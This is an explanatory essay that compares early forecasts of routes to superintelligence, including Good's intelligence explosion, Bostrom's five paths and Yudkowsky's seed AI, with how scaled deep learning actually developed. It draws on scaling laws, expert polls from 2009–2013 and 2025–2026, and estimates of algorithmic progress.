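# Expected routes to superintelligence and the route AI took: early forecasts compared with scaled deep learning

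## The routes that were named, and how scaled deep learning works

Superintelligence means an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Between about 1993 and 2014, a few authors wrote about how such an intellect might arise and what dangers it would bring. The main ones were the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the researcher Carl Shulman. A route is the technology that first produces superintelligence, and these early risk writers named several, including a program that rewrites itself, a human brain copied into a computer, and humans with improved brains. The strongest AI of 2026 came from very large neural networks that learned from human writing and used enormous amounts of computing. Which route did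 the early risk writers expect, and does it matter that AI took another?

The route to superintelligence could matter a good deal, because much of what early forecasters wrote about danger, speed and cost assumed a particular kind of machine. A copied brain would begin with human motives. A program built from a few clever ideas might cost little and appear without warning. If AI is built another way, conclusions that relied on those assumptions need new support, though conclusions about intelligence in general may still hold.

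Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, which makes it less capable than a superintelligence. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom used a similar term, "human-level machine intelligence", for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is a little more demanding than AGI because many professions involve physical work. He thought superintelligence would follow shortly after human-level machine intelligence.

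### From Good's machine to Bostrom's five paths

The usual reason for expecting a short gap between the two levels goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

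This argument works for any kind of first machine, but Good thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. As a step toward that understanding, he offered a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning and memory. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

Vinge (1993) took up Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He named four means by which science might create greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up"; large computer networks that wake up together with their users; interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhumanly intelligent; and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005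 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which all but the biological route depend. He thought that amplifying human minds through interfaces and networks was very likely easier than creating AI.

Bostrom listed five paths in the second chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He kept Vinge's four in slightly different form and added whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer.

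| Path | On Vinge's list | Bostrom's verdict in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | The likeliest to arrive first, but of unknown length |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Likely to succeed eventually, with some chance of arriving first |
| Biological cognition | Yes | Clearly feasible, but slow, and good for a weak superintelligence at best |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Yes | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
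| Networks and organizations | Yes | Mainly a help to the other paths |

The ranking mixes how sure a path is with how fast it is. *SRG 4*, a post from an online group that read the book in 2014, summarizes the reasoning: emulation and biological enhancement should both succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, whereas the path to AI is less clear and may be discontinuous. So Bostrom ranked AI first for speed but found its timing the hardest to predict. He also expected work on emulation to contribute to AI before anyone finished an emulation. Biological enhancement could help the machine paths in a similar way, and *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, another guide to the book, shows this link as an arrow from smarter humans to AI and emulation.

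Scaled deep learning belongs in the table's top row, so Bostrom's first choice was right at that level of detail. The interesting disagreement is over what kind of AI would reach superintelligence, and his article in The Conversation is more specific about this than the table. It distinguishes AI that borrows principles from the brain, AI worked out from mathematics, and AI that relies on brute computational force. Bostrom wrote that nobody knew which would arrive first, but he preferred the mathematical approach because it would force programmers to understand what they were doing. He considered the other two undesirable because they could succeed without that understanding. He also noted that massive hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight.

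That remark comes close to what happened, though his example of brute force was the genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution by varying and selecting candidates. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier post from the same group, records that Bostrom also expected learning to be central to any human-level AI. He treated several parts of the eventual approach as possibilities, but the combination that succeeded, a brain-inspired network plus brute force plus a large part of what people have written, does not appear as a separate path.

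### How a network learns from text

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters the network as numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

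Training improves them by gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of text and has the network predict each next token. It then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 1.95 if it was one in seven. Backpropagation then works out, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch.

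For example, GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, so training adjusted all 175 billion parameters roughly 94,000 times.

Backpropagation makes the procedure practical. It calculates the slope for every parameter using about twice the computation needed to make the prediction. Evolution has no such shortcut, since each variant must be built and tested. Bostrom had estimated that repeating the evolution of intelligence on computers would remain computationally infeasible for a century, unless someone found a far more efficient way to search. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one participant replied that gradient descent might provide much of that efficiency, because its advantage over blind trial can grow in proportion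 to the number of parameters. For a network with ten billion parameters, the advantage would be a factor of ten billion.

Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of human-made text and other data. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains what the model must predict. A network can lower its loss by learning spelling and grammar, then facts, then how an argument or a piece of code tends to continue. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the training text for a model called Chinchilla. One large collection of web pages supplied 45% of it, and books supplied 30%. Most of the rest came from other web pages and news, with smaller shares from computer code and Wikipedia.

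Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a person, another model, or an answer-checking program scores the attempt. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can find methods this way that were not in its training text, although it starts from what it learned in pretraining.

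### What more computing buys

Scaling means improving a learned model by giving it more parameters, more data and more compute, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A scaling law is a formula that predicts the model's error from those quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one to the results:

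L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because human text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

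The published constants, E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the formula with these constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With this α, doubling a network's size cuts the size penalty by about a fifth.

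Compute follows from the same two quantities by a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation takes about twice as many, which adds four. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

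For GPT-3, the corrected loss formula gives a size penalty of about 0.06 and a data penalty of about 0.13, for a total loss of 2.01. These are estimates, since the formula's constants were fitted to another laboratory's text and models, but they indicate that GPT-3 had too little training text for its size. The same compute, used to train a network of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, would lower the predicted loss to 1.99. The improvement is small, but a better split between parameters and text could reach GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute.

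The best split comes from minimising L while holding C fixed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces D with C/(6N) and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which shows that the ideal number of tokens per parameter varies as C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β). Since α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to zero, and the ratio hardly changes with the budget, staying at around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers had been following an earlier scaling law, from 2020, which implied that most of any new compute should go into bigger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests.

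If a developer always chooses the best split, both penalties shrink together, as C to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.18. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the remaining distance to the floor E, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. Progress of this kind is expensive and has diminishing returns, but a developer can plan for it and buy it without anyone understanding thought any better than before. Good had expected that a better understanding of thought would be necessary. New ideas still help, and the 20-to-1 ratio, for example, made every FLOP go further.

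*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. The formula also predicts only how well a model guesses text. A fall in loss from 2.01 to 1.99 does not show which new problems the model will be able to solve, and the formula leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

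By December 2026 the strongest AI systems were large language models of this lineage, and they did much more than continue a text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook from October, describes how developers wrap a model in a "harness", a program that calls the model repeatedly, connects it to outside tools and feeds the results back in. Such agents reason in steps, write and run code, search the web and work with other agents, without a person directing each step. The book's introduction arranges these abilities in a cycle of recursive self-improvement, Good's idea of a loop in which AI makes better AI. No system yet outperformed the best people in practically every field. Strictly speaking, superintelligence could still arrive first by a different route from the one on which AI has come furthest.

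### What counts as a wrong forecast

A list of possible routes is not a prediction that each will succeed, so the entries that don't match the systems of 2026 are not all failed forecasts. Bostrom included brain-computer interfaces but judged them unlikely, in the same chapter, to lead to superintelligence, and he was right if they never do. Vinge made a stronger claim when he called the amplification of human minds very likely the easier road, and the record can count against that. A fair comparison therefore separates what each writer called likely from what they called only possible. It also separates forecasts from hopes. Bostrom liked the idea of an AI built from mathematics for safety reasons, but he did not say that it would come first.

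A forecast about the route also differs from a forecast about what follows from it. Good seems to have been mistaken about how much designers would have to understand about the brain, but his argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on a machine being better than people at designing machines, however it came about. Conversely, a writer might correctly expect AI to come before brain emulation and still be wrong about AI's cost, its likeness to a human mind, or how quickly it goes from human level to something far beyond.

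## What experts polled between 2009 and 2013 expected

The early risk writers did not list scaled deep learning as a separate route. This counts against them only if other people who knew the field expected this route. Three polls give some idea of what those people thought between 2009 and 2013, when neural networks were starting to overtake older methods. Each poll included a question about which kind of AI would reach human level.

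### Who answered

The smallest poll took place at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for people who wanted to build artificial general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports the answers of 21 attendees, 17 of them active AI researchers. The *AGI-09 Survey* page by the research group AI Impacts gives 2040 as the median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of an AI passing for human in conversation. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than most.

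For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled attendees at a conference held by their institute at Oxford University in January 2011. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. The median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. They described their respondents as self-selected and advised readers not to rely much on the results.

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran the largest poll, from November 2012 to May 2013, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses. The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 responses, while the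 most cited authors supplied 29.

Some people did not take part because they thought the whole subject misguided. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. To check whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 others and pressed them to reply. Three did, and their predicted dates were not noticeably later than those of the other respondents, but three people are too few to answer the question.

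The polls are also not fully independent of the early risk writers. Bostrom helped run two of them, and two of the four groups surveyed in his poll with Müller had attended conferences that one or both men organised. The group of most cited authors is the best check on what AI researchers outside that circle believed. *AGI-11 survey*, by AI Impacts, describes another poll, which reached 60 people at a 2011 conference but covered only when AGI would arrive and whether it would do good.

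### The approaches they favoured

Pollsters at AGI-09 asked respondents which software paradigm would produce the first AGI. The choices included neural networks, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, and a design that integrates several paradigms. A strong majority favoured the integrated design. No single technique had more than a few strong supporters, though probability theory did best. Ben Goertzel, one of the pollsters, was building an integrated system himself.

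Müller and Bostrom asked experts which approaches "might contribute the most" to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17.

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
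| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Another method that someone already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Swarms of simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

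The ingredients of scaled deep learning ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, and more than a third of respondents chose each one. But the top three approaches all suggest that builders would first need to know more about how minds work, or how to join separate faculties such as memory and reasoning into one design. Good had assumed this too, and the assumption seems to have been common. Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 89 people were asked when humans would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 5 answered that humans already did.

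Respondents could not choose networks, data and hardware together as a single approach. The percentages in the table add up to about 473%, so the average respondent picked between four and five approaches, and someone who picked neural networks might have expected them to be anything from the main method to a small component. At most 35.5% of respondents can have picked all three. If the choices had been independent, about 5%, or nine people, would have done so. Even those nine would not necessarily have expected a large network trained on a large amount of text to be enough.

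There are other reasons not to rely on the exact ranking. Müller and Bostrom put the question first mainly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before giving dates, and they wrote that the options were "not of much significance". Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About thirty people agreed that no method would ever contribute, yet only two said human-level AI would never have even a 10% chance of existing. Wording and audience evidently made a large difference too. Bayesian nets, which represent probabilities as a graph of linked facts, came last here, although probability theory had been the most popular single technique at AGI-09.

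The AGI-09 group seems to have misjudged the route most clearly on funding. Respondents said their dates would move by only a few years if AGI research received $100 billion a year, or $1 billion on some forms because of a typing error. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and several feared that so much money would slow progress by drawing scholars into administration. The journal version of the study, *How long until human-level AI?* by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), reports particular doubt about massive funding for only a few approaches. Scaled deep learning advanced on that kind of funding. Fortune (2025) described hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it.

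### How close to a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents directly how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology" (explained on the form as whole brain emulation), 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology", and 12 chose "completely artificial", which the form likened to the difference between birds and planes. If the three views were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time, so the poll gives no reason to say that its respondents leaned one way.

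It is also unclear which answer turned out best. Artificial neural networks borrow the idea of many simple connected units from the brain, which fits the middle option, but they learn by backpropagation from trillions of words, which children don't do. All three options concerned likeness to the brain as an organ, so none covered a machine that resembles people because it has learned from their writing.

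The 8 votes alone understate how seriously this audience took emulation. Respondents could also name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. Of 24 written answers, 8 mentioned brain emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. Others named understanding the core algorithms of the human brain, an AI as good as a human AI researcher, or AI mathematicians equal to the best human ones.

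In Müller and Bostrom's survey, interest in emulation was concentrated in the AGI group. There, 46% thought it might be among the main contributors, compared with none of the 29 respondents from the group of most cited AI authors. Emulation was the only approach on which the four groups differed significantly, and the AGI group accounted for roughly two-thirds of its support. With a sample of 29, the true share among leading researchers could still be as high as about one in ten, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Bostrom, who gave emulation some chance of arriving first, was closer to the view at the AGI conferences than to mainstream AI research, which never took it up as a likely path.

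Some AGI-09 respondents expected Nobel-quality science to be easier for a machine than passing for a person in conversation, which would require it to fake human errors and emotions and hide its superior abilities. Others expected conversation to come first. Pretraining has made imitation the easy part, because models learn to copy human habits from the start by predicting human text. One respondent came fairly close to anticipating this, suggesting that progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grade child.

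### How soon superintelligence would follow

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents how likely it was that, once human-level machines existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. The answers below are medians.

| Group | Responses | Year for a 50% chance of human-level machines | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
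|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts days to months. The typical respondent gave the transition a 10% chance of happening within two years, and so must have given a fast takeoff a chance of 10% or less. No group's median for two years was above 15%. Estimates for thirty years varied much more between groups, and the AGI group raised the overall figure of 75% considerably. The most cited authors gave about even odds that the transition would take longer than thirty years. The survey asked about machines that surpass everyone in most professions,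 which is a lower bar than superintelligence in the strict sense, so a stricter question might have drawn lower estimates.

Müller and Bostrom found no links worth reporting between the approaches respondents chose and their later answers. Respondents who picked brain emulation did not predict noticeably different dates or speeds from those who picked neural networks. This suggests that respondents either disagreed with some early risk writers, who argued that the route matters a lot for takeoff, or had not thought about the two questions together.

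### Asking again in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, pollsters no longer had to list the winning approach as one possibility among 17 and could ask about it directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, published that March (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds worked or studied mainly in academia, and 19% in corporate research. Most respondents (76%) said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Fortune contrasted this result with the views of AI company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that AGI could come as early as 2026.

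Many of those surveyed wanted something close to the integrated designs of AGI-09. Just over half answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8% of those estimated that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic AI, the older kind that works with explicit rules and logic. But the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake, because methods that rely on raw data and computing power have repeatedly beaten them.

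The AI agents of 2026 make this dispute harder to judge. A language model that writes a program and runs it is using symbolic methods, so believers in integration can claim some credit. But Sutton's side is ahead so far, because the model learned to write the program through training, whereas the integrated designs of 2009 relied on people to plan how the parts would fit together.

Progress since the survey also favours the minority who expected more from scaling. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected too little. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and better programs around the model had all continued to bring gains. However, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a November Stanford study that concluded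 that scaling is hitting limits. The 76% could still be right about AGI, but steady gains from the same methods are what one would expect if they were wrong.

Other recent polls address the route only indirectly. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers, mostly academics, around the end of 2024. Only 29% agreed that current language-model systems were intelligent, though respondents were less doubtful about future systems based on similar technology. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters polled in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, the same year that Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents gave in 2011. But the newer definition is more demanding, requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work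 for no more than five times the human cost.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), whether scaling is enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. One sceptical view is that current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the design that would. The second half of that claim matters for a poll about routes because, if scaled models designed a different kind of AI that reached AGI, the 76% would have been right about scaling but missed how AGI came about.

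## Yudkowsky's seed AI: a few insights and a self-improving program

Yudkowsky's route to superintelligence started with what he called a seed AI, a program that people write and that can then improve its own design. It would begin below human level, use its intelligence to redesign itself, and repeat the process with the intelligence it gained. People would have to understand intelligence well enough to write the seed, but the program would then do more and more of the work.

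### The plan and its dates

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a chain of software projects, each of which would make the next easier. Flare, a new programming language, would store programs in a form that let other programs attach notes about what each part did. Aicore would be a general AI framework with a separate module for each subject, and volunteers would extend it much as other volunteers had extended the Linux operating system. One module would cover programming, and once Aicore understood code well enough, it could translate any program, including itself, between readable source code and machine instructions, and rewrite it to run better. The last project, Elisson, would be the seed AI itself. Its designers would explain every part to it, from the low-level code to the reasons behind the whole design.

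Yudkowsky thought the closest thing yet to a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko solved problems with rules of thumb and could also revise those rules, and it had done things that no human had done in areas from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt at a complete artificial mind, and a fairly successful one, so he saw no long history of failure to explain. By 2002 he accepted that the reports of its success might be mildly exaggerated.

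Yudkowsky's target date was 2010, though he would have preferred 2005. He feared that weapons based on nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual atoms, could wipe out humanity around then, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first. He allowed about four years to give Aicore a substantial user base and six more for everything else. He estimated that if progress continued at its existing rate, AI would arrive in 2020, which is 20 to 30 years earlier than the median dates in polls taken a decade later. GPT-3 came out in 2020 but was well short of AGI.

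Yudkowsky expected the seed AI's design to be enormous, and he rejected the view that AI needed only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". But he thought the stock of basic ideas was nearly complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had said that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Yudkowsky did not know how much of that list remained, but he hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one more thinker of the right kind, himself, would be enough. The plan did not depend on finding another genius because he thought his existing ideas would do, though he also expected to laugh at them five years later.

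In July 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit meant to carry out the project. He then added a note scaling down the plan. He wrote that he had come to understand seed AI better, and that a private team might be able to build one in three stages, with fewer resources and without an open-source industry behind it.

### How each improvement would lead to the next

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the theory behind the project. He compared a mind to a body, whose organs do different jobs and depend on one another. The designers would have to identify the mind's main parts on five levels: code, the senses, concepts, single thoughts and deliberate reasoning. They could then build a crude version of every part. This mind would be weak but complete, and whatever intelligence it had could help with the next round of design.

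The program's first contributions would be small. It might improve a few components through the tedious work of trying variations and checking them against a measure of success that the programmers supplied. Later it would understand what a piece of code was for and replace it with a different method that served the same purpose. Later still it would understand how each part contributes to intelligence, and could invent new parts. Yudkowsky thought it might surpass human programmers at programming before it matched them in general ability, because its designers could give it a sense for code, comparable to vision, that humans lack.

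In a seed AI, each gain would also improve the program that produces the next one. Human knowledge helps people find more knowledge too, but their brains stay the same.

How far self-improvement goes depends on how many further improvements each one makes possible. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes. If each improvement leads on average to r others of equal size, the total from one initial improvement is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9, but it has no limit when r is 1 or above. In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew at what point improvement would become open-ended.

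Yudkowsky also made clear that the self-improvement loop could not produce intelligence from nothing. A program with little understanding would soon run out of improvements, as an optimizing compiler does when it speeds up other programs without changing what they do. In his strategy, general intelligence had to come first, and human programmers had to supply nearly all of it. The route therefore depended on the 2002 paper's theory of mind at least as much as on self-improvement. This dependence was the route's weak point because the paper, as he acknowledged, described the parts of a mind without explaining how to build them.

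Yudkowsky had imagined a program that edits itself directly. The AI agents of 2026 fit this picture only in part. They can help write the programs that train their successors, but most of their abilities are encoded in billions of parameters set by gradient descent, which nobody can read or edit the way a programmer reads and edits code. Testing whether a proposed design is better normally requires training a new network, which takes compute.

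### Why algorithms came before hardware

Hardware came near the end of the 1999 plan. If Elisson outgrew the institute's machines, the team would rent a supercomputer for a few days. If none was powerful enough, researchers would keep working on the program and try again when a better one appeared. Brute force was a fallback in case nanotechnology came first and made computers vastly faster. A seed AI might then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky did not know whether this could reach human intelligence, but he thought evolution's success made it worth a try.

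Yudkowsky used the growth of the human brain to compare biological and electronic hardware. By his 2002 figures, brains tripled in size relative to the body over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. The prefrontal region, which is important for planning, also grew to twice the size expected for a primate brain that large. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, so computers would match this combined sixfold increase in 3.9 years. Yet six chimpanzees are no match for one human, which suggests that a change in the brain's design accounted for most of the difference. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is more software than hardware.

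The same figures are also consistent with the view that enlarging a working design can bring large new abilities, which is closer to what happened with language models. Humans may be capable of science because their brains, built on much the same plan as a chimpanzee's, are a few times larger. But evolution changed the brain's size and wiring together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

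Yudkowsky also argued that evolution is a poor designer. It cannot plan, and it has great difficulty making two changes that help only in combination. For example, the genetic code uses 64 three-letter words to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Many of the words are redundant, but evolution has not given the spare ones a new use, because changing one would damage nearly everything that already depends on it. Engineers routinely make coordinated changes, so they might find a better design than the brain's. They could also run it on chips that perform billions of steps a second, whereas neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Yudkowsky was therefore not discouraged by his own estimate that the brain's raw computing power far exceeded that of any supercomputer in 2002. In later blog posts, he claimed that current hardware was already sufficient for AI.

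Scaled deep learning, the route that worked, needed more computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, which performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have needed ten years to train GPT-3. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that its designers understood, and nobody has written one, so this does not refute him. But hardware was a real obstacle for anyone who lacked the missing theory. In 2002 he remarked in passing that an AI project with an important result might attract the money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power, which was closer to what happened.

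### The argument against networks that nobody understands

The 2002 paper treats neural networks mainly as an example of what had gone wrong in AI. Yudkowsky thought researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence as an equation explains motion. Early enthusiasts had advertised neural networks as sharing the brain's parallel architecture, but he replied that they shared at most an earthworm's. He accepted that, with enough computing power, a network could learn any problem on which small changes lead steadily to better results, but he did not think this amounted to general intelligence. Predicting text turned out to be a problem of this kind, and networks that became good at it also gained much of the general ability he expected only from a complete design.

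Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) recalled that some early researchers had expected a layered network to be intelligent once backpropagation had trained it. He considered this belief closer to alchemy than to engineering, because it did not rest on any account of how the network would produce intelligence. An alchemist could not explain why a mixture of chemicals would turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead, whereas a civil engineer can explain why a bridge will hold 30 tons.

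Yudkowsky also criticised neural networks in blog posts in 2008, and readers disagree about how much the criticism covers. His defenders distinguish two ways to scale up a network. A programmer can choose a fixed procedure for the network to run and enlarge the network, or can train it by gradient descent until it learns procedures that nobody programmed. On their reading, Yudkowsky expected only networks with a fixed procedure to fail. Critics answer that the obvious meaning of the posts was wrong, and that predictions this vague are too easy to defend afterwards.

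The defence is hard to accept in full because the draft chapter mentions backpropagation, which is how networks learn. But the passage criticises the researchers' reasons, which can be bad even if what they believe is true. Yudkowsky also described a future in which researchers build an AI by accumulating working algorithms, without deeply understanding the combined system, and then wrongly trust it to be friendly. He presented this as a path to catastrophe, so he must have thought it possible. It is also a fairly good description of how scaled deep learning developed. His mistake was to put his effort and hopes into the other path, where understanding comes first.

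### How much better algorithms have contributed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times more efficient each year. The estimate supports Yudkowsky's belief in the value of ideas, since better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for the same performance. The same paper cites an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the true gain may be about ten times smaller, because compute and measured efficiency rose together and are hard to separate. Efficiency would still have doubled about once a year in that case.

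The gain from a better algorithm may vary with scale, so a single figure for it can be misleading. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute. To match the new method, the old one needs compute in proportion to C^(q/p), so the new method's advantage is proportional to C^(q/p − 1). If p and q are equal, the advantage is constant. If q is a fifth larger than p, the advantage roughly quadruples with every thousandfold increase in compute.

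Several older studies found that new network designs hardly changed the exponent. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tended to depend on compute, and that all the compute-dependent ones it examined changed the attention mechanism. When a network processes a token, attention lets it draw on the most relevant other tokens. Attention is the core of the transformer, the 2017 network design from which modern language models descend. Compute-dependent advances are a problem for the idea that a small team with modest computers could succeed, because their main benefits may not show up in small experiments.

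The same progress may also be counted twice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that several improvements together can bring less than the product of their separate gains, and that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view can fairly claim the transformer as an insight, and the extra compute would have achieved much less without something like it. But it was an insight into how to learn efficiently from data on the available chips. It did not explain how concepts or reasoning work, and developers could use it without the theory of the mind that a seed AI required.

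They can also argue that researchers need huge training runs because they don't understand intelligence well, and that designers who did would need far less data and computation. This may well be true, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than a large model does. But the 1999 plan also depended on a guess about what people could achieve soonest, and 27 years later the inefficient method has made the most progress.

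### What became of the institute's project

The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI. Yudkowsky wrote at the end of the 2002 paper that he intended to try as soon as the institute found funding. Within a few years, he considered everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete and no longer thought the paper's theory useful for building an AI from scratch.

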